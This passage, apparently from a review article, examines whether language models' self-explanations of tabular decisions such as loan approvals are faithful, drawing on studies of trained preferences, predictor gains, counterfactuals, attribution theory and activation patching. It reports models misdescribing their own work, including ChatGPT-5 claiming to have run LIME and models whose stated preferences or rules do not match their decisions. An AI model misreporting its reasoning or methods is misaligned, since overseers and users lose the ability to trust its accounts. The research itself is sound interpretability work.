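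These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also intervened. They found the parts that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest of the new adapter and ran the other task. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful models to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

Every faithful model was built on the later version and every unfaithful model on the earlier one, so the difference in similarity could reflect the extra training rather than the accuracy of the reports. To avoid this problem, Atkinson and colleagues looked at the step-1,000 version alone, where some characters' reports were much more accurate than others. Similarity tended to be higher for characters with more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375. The similarity scores also overlap too much to classify an individual model.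 The researchers regard high similarity as good evidence that a model's reports are faithful, but don't treat low similarity as strong evidence that they aren't.

The results count against choices and reports relying on wholly separate records of the preference, at least in the faithful models. If the records were separate, the parts that matter for choices should not do so much to restore reports, or vice versa. But a model could use the same stored preference, such as "high interest rate: good", to choose a loan in one conversation and describe that preference in another, without ever monitoring how it combined the five attributes. The researchers also restored a trained preference rather than changing it to a new value, so it is unknown whether reports would follow a weight switched from +70 to −70.

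### Can a new run explain an old one?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that when a user asks a model why it refused a loan, the answer is just another run of the model, which repeatedly predicts a plausible next word. A real explanation would have to draw on what produced the refusal, such as the activations or parameters involved, and the model can't do that if it has no access to them when it writes the explanation. Asking for the decision and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, because the explanation is still only predicted text. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to explain.

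Sarkar's argument is strongest when it concerns causes rather than accuracy. Sarkar can grant that a model often names the right columns. Someone who has read about lending could do the same for a bank they have never visited, but this would not count as explaining the bank's decision. Ordinary training rewards plausible text, whether or not it is faithful. On this view, even a perfect rank correlation would leave the explanation ungrounded.

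Sarkar states the condition about access, on which the argument depends, but doesn't establish it. A new run uses the same parameters as the old one, so if they contain a preference for high interest rates, it can affect both the choice and the later report. Because Plunkett and colleagues used random weights, the reports are very unlikely to be accurate through coincidence or common knowledge. Atkinson and colleagues add evidence that choices and reports can use the same parts of the network. Together, the two studies counter the general claim that a self-report can't reflect what drives a model's decisions.

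The two studies don't resolve Sarkar's argument about individual decisions. The reports in both describe lasting preferences, and the models gave them in conversations where they had not stated a choice. A loan officer who asks about a refusal wants to know about the particular run that produced it.

When the question follows the decision in the same conversation, the network carries forward some information about its earlier processing. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence they had changed. At the most favourable setting, it was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. But identifying the altered sentence is much less than explaining a decision. A simple classifier could find that sentence from the activations 99.1% of the time, and it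 beat chance even in an untrained network. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success on this task need not mean that a model has broad access to its own computation.

Sarkar's practical advice holds up better than his theoretical claim. He wants products to warn users that a model's account of its own output does not explain how the model produced it. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made accurate choices but misreported its preferences, and a user could not have detected this from its answers.

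### From trained-in weights to ordinary loan decisions

The accuracy figures don't carry over to untrained decisions. Plunkett and colleagues measured correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 in two OpenAI models released in 2024, after training them on thousands of examples that followed a simple additive rule. A lender's model may not follow an additive rule. Fine-tuning may also create the ability to self-report rather than reveal an existing one. Singh and colleagues make this objection to several studies, arguing that training can install a mechanism for one task without showing that ordinary models have a general capacity for self-report.

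Evidence from models without this training is less encouraging. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which covers twelve models from six developers, argues that what models say about themselves is generic. It finds no sign that more capable models are better at describing their behaviour in other contexts. Before training, most of Atkinson and colleagues' Qwen models reported their preferences more accurately than chance. The researchers attribute this to common sense shaping both the choices and the reports, so it isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

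The failures are more informative for a lender than the positive results. Several Qwen models learned to choose well but could not accurately report how they chose, even though each character's rule was only five fixed numbers. Good decisions therefore don't guarantee good explanations, and there is little reason to expect better when the rule is more complicated and nobody has checked it. The positive results show only that accurate reports are possible, and that where a model stores a preference can affect whether the model reports it.

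Known weights could also be used to check the methods that measure feature reliance. A researcher could train random preferences about loans into a copy of the lender's model, then see whether column deletion, SHAP or a fitted regression recovers them. A method that misses a trained weight is a poor way to check self-reports when the weights are unknown.

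## Whether self-explanations help predict a model's decisions

It may often be enough for a lender to know what the model will do with the next application, without a correct ranking of every column. A more practical test of an explanation may therefore be whether an observer who reads it predicts the model's decisions on similar applications better than one who doesn't.

An explanation can do well on this test even if its ranking is poor. Suppose the lender's model ranks debt first, then region, age, job and income. The lender takes 500 refused applications, changes one column in each (100 applications per column) and counts how many decisions change.

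| Feature | Self-reported rank | Decisions changed, out of 100 | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 90 | 1 |
| Region | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Age | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Job | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Income | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The squared rank differences add up to 20, so Spearman's rho is 0. An observer who hasn't read the explanation and always expects another refusal predicts 400 of the 500 decisions correctly. This rises to 480 for an observer who has read that debt matters most and expects a change only when debt changes. The ranking correctly puts debt first, which is the one column that usually changes the decision, and its mistakes about the other four columns barely reduce the observer's accuracy.

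Conversely, even a perfect ranking might not improve the observer's predictions if the observer already assumed that debt would decide the outcome.

### Predicting the answer to a similar row

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The model under test makes a decision about a row and explains it. A second model, the predictor, sees the row, the decision and an altered row, and predicts the first model's decision on the altered row. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is:

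gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

In the lender example, the observer's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.96, a gain of 0.16. The normalised gain is 0.16/0.20 = 0.80, so the explanation removes 80% of the observer's errors. A normalised gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative one means it made the predictions worse.

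Six of the seven datasets are tables with 8 to 13 features. They cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving a company, income above $50,000 in the 1994 US census, and responses to a bank's marketing campaign. The seventh, Moral Machines, is about which group of people a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill.

For the six tables, the researchers grouped numbers such as age into bands and paired each row with other rows from the same table that differed in at most two features. Using existing rows avoids most impossible cases. An earlier method they tried, which changes one feature at a time, produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. They also chose the paired rows so that the correct answers were mixed. The full test used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, with five models as predictors.

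Each model's explanation included a detailed assessment and a ranked list of the most important factors, and the predictor read both. The gain therefore applies to the whole explanation, and a lender who saw only the list might gain less.

### Results for the 18 models

Every model's explanations improved the predictions on average. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table gives results for the smallest and largest Qwen and Gemma models and for two models from each of the other families. The last column gives the share of pairs on which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

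| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
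| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models gave less useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, bigger models had no clear advantage. More reasoning effort also made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanations written for users, which averaged 135 words, were more helpful than the much longer reasoning the models produced before answering.

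No explanation could have made the predictions perfect, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same row. An observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%, more than twice the gain from the explanations.

The normalised gain also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on Moral Machines, where all the Gemma models' explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain there was −30.4%.

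Mayne and colleagues also tried a second baseline on the Qwen models, in which the predictor without the explanation saw only the altered row. The results were again positive, but this comparison mixes the benefit of reading the explanation with the benefit of seeing the original decision, so the main baseline is the better test of an explanation. For example, Qwen 3 0.6B had the smallest gain in the main test but the largest under the second baseline. It gave almost the same answer to every row of a dataset, so seeing one decision was enough to predict most of the others.

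### Fewer false alarms

Much of the improvement came from predictors predicting a change less often. When the model's decision had stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. The other four predictors improved in the same way, though the stronger ones made fewer of these mistakes to begin with.

The explanations raised gpt-oss-20b's overall accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, and the drop in false alarms could account for the whole gain. It would be enough if the decision stayed the same in 63% of pairs. If the decision stayed the same more often, the explanations must have made gpt-oss-20b worse at spotting real changes.

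Mayne and colleagues reasonably count the correction of this bias as a benefit of the explanations, but an observer who always repeated the original decision would never wrongly predict a change and wouldn't need an explanation. If decisions stayed the same in 75% of pairs, that observer would be right 75% of the time, while the predictors without explanations averaged about 71%. Adding this observer as a third baseline would show how much the explanations help predict when a decision changes, which is what a lender would most want to know.

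### Another model's explanation as a control

The gain could also come from general knowledge. A predictor that knows little about why people leave their jobs might do better after reading any sensible account of how low pay and long commutes lead people to quit. The account would help as long as the model's decisions fit the usual pattern, even if the account played no part in them.

To control for this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model that had made the same decision but belonged to a different family. This is close to the control that Nisbett and Wilson wanted for human judges. The table shows average normalised gains for the top three models in each family.

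| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanation helped observers predict its decisions more than other models' explanations did, and the 95% intervals for the differences all exclude zero. But explanations from the other models, which took no part in the decision, produced 88% to 95% of the gain. For an observer who starts at about 71% accuracy, using the model's own explanation instead of another model's adds between 0.5 and just over 1 percentage point.

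Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage as evidence of "privileged self-knowledge". It is certainly evidence that the explanations contain something specific to the model, and one of their examples shows what that might be. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman on a low salary would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had been there for less than three years, while Sonnet stressed that her pay and position were low for someone of her age with a degree. In the altered row, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when they read its own explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other model's.

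Either model could have written such an explanation without observing its own decision. If GPT-5.2 generally treats short tenure as the main warning sign, it could write that before being given any employee's data. A stricter control would give the predictor that general account instead of the model's explanation of the actual decision. If the explanation of the actual decision still improved predictions more, the advantage would have to come from something about that decision.

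### Explanations that mislead every predictor

The researchers call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened for about 15% of pairs with the worst small model and 6% to 9% with most of the larger ones. The definition can include explanations that didn't cause the mistakes, since the predictors might have been wrong anyway. It also leaves out explanations that misled four of the five predictors.

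Some explanations are hard to reconcile with the model's other decisions. In one Moral Machines scenario, the car could continue ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same two choices.

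To find out which features went with misleading explanations, Mayne and colleagues calculated a relative risk for each:

relative risk(j) = misleading rate when j changed / misleading rate when j did not change

In the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead every predictor in pairs where education differed. The relative risk was 1.60 in the detailed results, but about 1.4 in the main text. At 1.60, if explanations misled every predictor in 5% of pairs with the same education, they would do so in 8% of pairs where it differed. The relative risk was 1.29 for occupation and close to 1.0 for race, sex and age. In the breast cancer data, radiation therapy had the highest relative risk, at 1.83.

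An important feature isn't always hard to explain. The degree of malignancy influenced breast cancer predictions the most, but its relative risk was about normal. Radiation therapy may be harder to explain because it lowers the risk of recurrence, but doctors tend to give it to higher-risk patients. An explanation that mentions it may leave the predictor unsure which way changing it would shift the answer.

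The results for race and sex are mildly reassuring. The researchers conclude that explanations mislead mostly because it is hard to describe how relevant features were used, rather than because the model is trying to hide social bias. But a relative risk of 1.0 doesn't show that race had no effect, or that the explanations disclosed its effect. If changing race rarely changes the answer, an explanation that omits race will rarely mislead anyone, and the few cases where race matters will hardly affect the average.

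The data may include one such case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000. Its explanation relied mainly on her occupation and discussed women's lower pay, but didn't mention race or marital status. When she was changed to Black and divorced, with everything else the same, the model predicted that she did not earn more than $50,000. Because both features changed together, this pair doesn't show whether race, marital status or the combination mattered.

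### Changes that a model proposes itself

A researcher can also ask the model itself what would change its decision, rather than asking an observer to predict this. The model then gives a *counterfactual explanation*, an altered input that, according to the model, would have led to a different answer, such as "With debts of £6,000, I would have approved this loan." This is only a self-report until someone tests it, but the test takes just one more run, in which the lender changes the debt to £6,000 and sees whether the model approves the loan. Checking a list of important features requires a separate measurement.

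In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of self-report. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as product listings from different shops, describe the same thing. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B each gave a decision, an importance score for every attribute and a counterfactual in a single response. The tests covered ten datasets and three prompts.

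To see whether the scores and the counterfactual agreed, the researchers calculated how much of the total score belonged to the attributes that the counterfactual changed:

alignment = sum of scores for changed attributes / sum of all scores

Suppose a language model compares two cameras and assigns importance scores of 0.7 to the camera's model name, 0.2 to the sensor and 0.1 to the price. If the counterfactual it proposes for reversing the decision changes only the sensor, the alignment is 0.2. The counterfactual leaves the name unchanged, even though the name has the highest score.

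One model's average alignment was between 0.72 and 0.78, depending on the prompt, and the other two models' averages ranged from 0.06 to 0.43. The ranking of the models is uncertain because the high scores belong to ChatGPT-5 in the paper's chart, but Claude has the better agreement in its text. When the models scored individual words instead of whole attributes, no average exceeded 0.25.

Low alignment suggests a contradiction but does not prove one, since a decision can depend heavily on one attribute and still be reversed by changing another. High alignment is easy to get, because a counterfactual that changes every attribute always scores 1. Claude's output also described giving negative scores to attributes on which the two records agreed. If Claude did this, positive and negative scores could nearly cancel in the total, and the ratio would mean very little.

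The researchers then checked the counterfactuals by running the models on them. At the attribute level, the proposed change reversed the decision 63% to 81% of the time, so a loan applicant who followed such advice would often be refused again. An established method called CERTA reversed the decision every time, but it was almost certain to, because it keeps copying values from another record until the decision changes.

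Unchecked self-reports can still save work. Teofili and colleagues collected the attributes that a model rated highest under the three prompts and let methods such as CERTA search only those, rerunning the model to check whether they affected its decisions. This narrower search worked about as well as a full search and used far fewer tokens.

The models gave less useful answers when the researchers asked how they had produced their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and supplied the formulas, but a model can't run LIME's many perturbations while writing a single response. In some responses, it described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude said it had roughly compared the attributes and had not run a formal method. Llama's account varied between records.

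### Rules that a model writes as code

A model can also state a complete rule, which leaves an observer nothing to interpret. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave 160 labelled points from a table with two numerical columns to Claude Opus 4.6, which predicted the labels of 40 more. In the same response, the model explained its rule in words and wrote it as a short formula in code. The researchers ran this test once for each of 20 artificial patterns, such as stripes, spirals and checkerboards. The columns had no meaningful names, so the model couldn't use common knowledge about which features usually predict which outcomes.

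| Comparison with the true pattern | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Predictions and explanation both matched | 6 |
| Predictions matched, explanation didn't | 4 |
| Neither matched | 10 |

The researchers compared the explanations by eye with the pattern that generated the data, and found that they failed to match in 14 of the 20 tasks. The explanations were therefore a poor guide to the pattern, but this doesn't mean that 70% of them were unfaithful to the model. In ten of those 14 tasks, the model's predictions were also wrong, so a wrong rule could accurately describe how the model reached them.

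The four tasks in the middle row are better evidence of unfaithfulness. If the predictions follow the true pattern and the stated rule describes a different one, the rule probably didn't produce the predictions. The other tasks could easily be tested directly by running the formula on the 40 points and counting how often it gives the model's own answers. When the rule is written in code, this test requires no predictor model and no judgement about what an explanation means.

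The required format may also have prevented an accurate answer. In a separate experiment with similar two-column patterns, Garnelo and Czarnecki found that copying the label of the nearest known point reproduced 91.0% of Claude's predictions. If Claude was doing something like this, an accurate explanation would be "I gave each point the same label as its neighbours". A short formula using only the two columns can't express that without listing the known points, so the request for a formula would have led Claude to state a neater rule than the one it used.

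## What sensitivity to inputs reveals about internal computation

If Garnelo and Czarnecki had run Claude's formula and reproduced all 40 of Claude's labels, they would have had an accurate summary of its predictions, but they still wouldn't have known whether Claude used the formula to produce them. Perturbation tests can also describe a model's predictions without showing how it computes them.

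Suppose the lender changes an applicant's debt from £18,500 to £4,000, and the model's decision changes from "refuse" to "approve". If the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, the result shows that the output depends on the debt figure for this change in this prompt. Information about the figure must therefore have reached the output by some route through the network, but the result doesn't show which route, or what the network combined the figure with on the way.

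A decision that stays the same shows much less. The model may have ignored debt or used it in a way that this one change didn't reveal.

### Redundant columns and combinations

Suppose a model approves anyone with a high income or high savings, and treats a missing value as low.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Decision | Without income | Without savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | high | approve | approve | approve |
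| B | high | low | approve | refuse | approve |
| C | low | high | approve | approve | refuse |
| D | low | low | refuse | refuse | refuse |

For applicant A, removing either column alone doesn't change the decision, but removing both does. The same is true of salary and monthly pay. Testing groups of columns can find such cases, but a 20-column table has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Even a complete set of group tests may not show how the model used the columns. The model might check both columns and combine the results, or check income first and look at savings only if income is low. Savings played a part in A's approval only under the first method, but every removal gives the same result under both. Shapley values can't distinguish the methods either, because they split the credit equally between income and savings in both cases. The order in which the researcher adds columns need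 not match the order in which the model uses them.

Some columns matter only in combination with others. Suppose an application gives a pay amount and a pay period, and the model approves anyone who earns at least £24,000 a year. An applicant with "2,500" and "monthly" earns £30,000 a year and is approved, but changing "monthly" to "annual" leads to a refusal. For an applicant with "30,000" and "annual", changing the period makes no difference, because £30,000 a month is also enough. The pay period matters only for amounts from £2,000 up to £24,000, so its flip rate depends mostly on how many applicants fall in that range.

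Annual pay decides these cases, and it isn't a column in the table. A model that answered "annual pay" would be describing its decision well, but a self-reported ranking restricted to column names doesn't allow that answer.

### Correlated columns and the attribution theorem

Correlated columns create a similar ambiguity. If accuracy barely falls when the income column is removed, the model may never have used income, or it may now be estimating income from job and age.

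Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a more general result about correlated features. They consider all the models that a training procedure could produce from the same data, each with its own importance score for every feature. They then define three properties of a ranking:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it puts income above debt whenever that model's scores do.
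- It is *stable* if the same ranking applies to every model.
- It is *complete* if it always puts one of any two features ahead, with no ties.

The theorem is that no ranking can have all three properties if the models have the *Rashomon property*. Models have this property if, for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher.

To prove this, suppose one model scores income above debt and another scores debt above income. A complete ranking must put one of them first. If it puts income first, a stable ranking must do so for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second. Putting debt first would instead make it unfaithful to the first model.

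The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption, so its importance depends on how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it holds when training involves some randomness and treats the correlated features alike. It fails if training always produces the same model or inherently favors one feature. They checked the proof by computer, which verifies the deduction but doesn't show whether real models meet the condition.

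The researchers' experiments show that correlation alone does not make the order of two features unstable. In a simulated lending system with five correlated income features, 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 XGBoost models the researchers used. But on LendingClub data, none of the correlated pairs had an unstable order, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. The paper's opening example, in which income and debt-to-income ratio each come first in about half of retrained models, also looks exaggerated. In the researchers' synthetic credit data, the order of these two features reversed only 8% of the time, despite a correlation of 0.99.

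The researchers recommend giving up completeness. Averaging SHAP values over many retrained models gives interchangeable features nearly equal values, and a lender can report those features as tied.

The theorem still allows a self-reported ranking to be both faithful and complete for the one language model that a lender uses, because "stable" means stable across separately trained models. The theorem matters more if the lender checks that model's self-report against XGBoost's importances, or assumes that last year's ranking applies to a retrained version. "Faithful" is also a weak condition here, because it only requires the ranking to match the importance scores, even if those scores miss a redundant column.

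Evidence from language models is limited. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times and ranked words by attention weights, which determine how much the network draws on each word. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs. They call this preliminary evidence rather than an extension of the theorem, partly because attention weights are not SHAP values.

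### Rows that no applicant would submit

Deletion can make correlated columns look less important than they are. Replacing their values can do the opposite.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied tests that shuffle one column among the rows and measure how much the predictions get worse. They generated data in which the outcome was a known weighted sum of ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Three other features had the same weight as each of these two. With linear regression, the tests ranked all the features correctly. With random forests and neural networks, they ranked the correlated pair above the three features of equal weight, and often above a feature with a larger weight.

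The cause is *extrapolation*. If two columns normally rise together, shuffling either creates rows where one is high and the other is low. Almost no such rows appear in the training data, so the model's predictions on them can be erratic. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a table has columns for sex and pregnancy, and shuffling could produce as many pregnant men as pregnant women.

In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two correlated features. A random forest learned this well for ordinary rows, but its predictions for unusual combinations of the two also varied with the irrelevant feature. The perturbation result correctly reflected that dependence, and would mislead only if taken to describe how the forest handles real cases.

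SHAP has the same weakness, according to *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026). One of the paper's remedies is to shuffle only the part of a column that the other columns can't predict. For income, the researcher would predict each applicant's income from the rest of the application, then add the gap between another applicant's actual and predicted incomes. To keep the results within the observed range, the method first converts each column to a standard bell-shaped scale and converts it back at the end. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if a statistical model called the Gaussian copula describes how the columns vary together.

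This method suits numbers better than text such as job titles. It also measures something different, which is how much the model uses information available only in the column being tested. If salary and monthly pay are exact duplicates, each predicts the other perfectly, so nothing is left to shuffle. Both would score zero, even if the model based every decision on pay.

When a field is masked with "[UNKNOWN]", that value can itself affect a language model's decision. A sensible control is to mask a field that shouldn't matter, such as the application number. If masking the application number changes 8% of decisions and masking region changes 9%, there is little evidence that the model uses region.

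### Two procedures with the same decisions

Better perturbations would reduce these problems, but no input test can separate two procedures that always give the same output.

If each of the lender's five columns has three possible values and can also be missing, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible applications. One model adds up points for each column and refuses any applicant whose total is below a cut-off. Another stores a decision for every possible application and looks it up. If the stored decisions match the first model's, every deletion and replacement has the same effect on both models. Their flip rates, Shapley values and fitted regressions are therefore identical, although the statement "I added up points for each column" is true only of the first.

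A ranking is less vulnerable than this sentence if it claims only that debt affects the decisions more than age does. It becomes a claim about procedure if it also lists the columns the model considered. For applicant A, "I considered income and savings" is accurate only if the model checked both columns rather than stopping after income.

Researchers test only some of the possible inputs, so even procedures that differ can be hard to tell apart. For example, the nearest-point rule matched 91.0% of Claude's two-column predictions, while a Gaussian process, which draws on all the known points and gives nearby ones more weight, matched 91.6%. These calculations differ, but their scores are too similar to be a good basis for deciding which is closer to Claude's. On tables with more columns, the best of 252 conventional models matched only 64.8% of Claude's predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki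 say that their account describes behaviour and leaves the internal mechanism unknown.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, apply this objection to tests of self-explanations in general. Such tests change an input, or build a new one from the explanation, and check whether the model's outputs are consistent. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that this measures *self-consistency*, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could decide with one part of the network, explain with another, and still produce outputs that agree.

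They also compared existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and the tests gave different results for the same models and data. If all the tests measured faithfulness well, they should agree more.

CC-SHAP compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. If debt accounts for most of the "refuse" output but job accounts for most of the explanation, the score is low. Its developers present this as a small step closer to the model's internals but still call it a measure of self-consistency.

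The argument that consistency isn't sufficient for faithfulness seems right, but whether it is necessary depends on the test. If a model checks both columns for applicant A, its report "I considered income and savings" is faithful. But if the two columns are redundant, so either one alone leads to the same decision, the report fails a test that removes one column at a time and requires the decision to change.

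Other researchers still define faithfulness partly in terms of behaviour. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) defines it as how far an explanation reflects and is consistent with the model's "answer-generating behavior". In one test, the researchers edit an explanation to support a different answer, put it in a new prompt, and count the explanation as faithful if the model's answer changes to match. But a model that goes along with whatever is in its prompt would also pass, so the test illustrates Parcalabescu and Frank's concern.

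Looking inside the network may not easily settle whether an explanation is faithful. Nobody has established how much the parts that produce the answer can differ from the parts that produce the explanation before the explanation stops being faithful. Atkinson and colleagues' internal study of trained preferences compared those parts directly, but it too found a range of overlap and no clear cut-off.

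### Probing and patching a loan decision

*Probing* and *activation patching* are the two standard ways to examine a network's internal computation. As *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, probing shows what information is present in the network, while activation patching shows which internal states causally affect the output. The lender could combine the two in one test.

1. Write two applications that differ only in debt, so that the model approves one (£4,000) and refuses the other (£18,500).
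2. Run the model on a few thousand other applications and save the activations at each layer. Train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict from them whether debt is high, and test it on new applications.
3. Run the low-debt application and save its activations.
4. Run the high-debt application, but at one layer and one position in the text, replace the activations with the saved ones.
5. Measure how far the output moves towards approval, and repeat for other layers and positions.
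6. Make the same replacements while the model ranks the features, and check whether debt moves down the list.

The usual measure for step 5 is:

patch score = (patched output − high-debt output) / (low-debt output − high-debt output)

If the probability of approval is 0.80 with low debt, 0.20 with high debt and 0.65 after the patch, the score is (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.75. The patched activations therefore carry much of the information about debt that affects this decision. Replacing the activations for the debt figure at the start of the network would give a score of 1, but this would reveal nothing new because it amounts to changing the debt figure in the application, so patching later layers is more informative.

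The probe alone would not be enough, because a network can hold information that it doesn't use. Garnelo and Czarnecki's results show a similar gap in Claude's behavior between reading columns and using them to work out an answer. When they put the correct answers in one column of a table, Claude could find and copy them from among as many as 60 other columns. But when it had to work out the answers from 16 or more columns, it usually did no better than always choosing the most common answer.

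Correlation is a problem for probes too. A probe trained to detect high debt may be detecting low income instead, if the two usually go together. Matched pairs of applications that differ only in debt avoid this.

Step 6 makes the test relevant to self-reports, as switching a trained weight from +70 to −70 would. If the decision changes but the self-reported ranking doesn't, the ranking may come from general knowledge about lending.

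Patching could also distinguish the two ways of approving applicant A. The researcher would leave both columns in the prompt but block income's contribution late in the network. A model that had already combined both columns should still approve A because of the savings, while a model that had checked income and skipped savings should have no remaining basis for approval. Removing income from the prompt can't distinguish these two models, because the second would then check savings from the start.

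### Compensation and other faults of internal tests

If the model still approves A, this test doesn't show whether savings were contributing all along or later layers started using savings only because the researcher blocked income.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation of this kind in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. After the replacement, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and some other late layers that normally reduce the score of the most likely answer reduced it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of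 the lost score.

McGrath and colleagues explain the effect with a small formula. The output y is the sum of a main part x, which normally equals the input u, and a backup f:

y = x + f, where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

In the intact system, x supplies the whole output. If a researcher sets x to zero, the backup supplies u and the output is unchanged, so x appears to have no effect. If a backup restored 70% of the lost effect, a layer that normally adds 10 points to an answer's score would seem to add only 3.

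The Hydra effect is evidence about interventions inside the network. It shows that internal tests can have a redundancy problem too, though in a different form from input tests. It doesn't show that column deletion underestimates reliance, because deleting a column changes the prompt and leaves the network intact.

Layers also counteract each other without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the network's running state. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where a negative value means opposite directions. The effect was strongest for tokens such as numbers, dates and punctuation, which make up much of a table row. A probe could therefore find information about debt at one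 layer that the next layer partly removes.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a patch can change several correlated variables at once, put the network into a state that no real input would produce, or miss a second circuit that does the same job. Deleting and shuffling columns have similar problems. The paper recommends adding control patches of unrelated states and testing the result on new prompts. Results also may not carry over between models. In experiments on multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) found that the same intervention pointed to different internal arrangements in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

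Even careful study of a model's internals may not identify a single procedure. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested the usual criteria for internal explanations in small networks and found that several incompatible explanations could satisfy them at every stage of the process. A researcher who looked inside the lender's model might still be unable to tell whether it adds up points or does something else.

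### Internal studies of numbers and tables

Most of the relevant studies of internal computation cover only a small part of a tabular decision, the comparison of two numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained probes to estimate each number's size from a model's activations. These estimates were too rough to show which number was larger when the two were within about 15% of each other, such as incomes of £31,000 and £28,000. Probes trained directly on which number was larger did much better in four of seven open models, which suggests that those models compare the numbers as well as storing their rough sizes.

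*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) traces such a comparison in more detail. The model copies information about the first number to the position of the second and adds the two representations. Groups of neurons then compare the numbers within particular ranges. The researchers also found a single direction in the activations that controls the answer, a causal effect that a probe alone couldn't establish.

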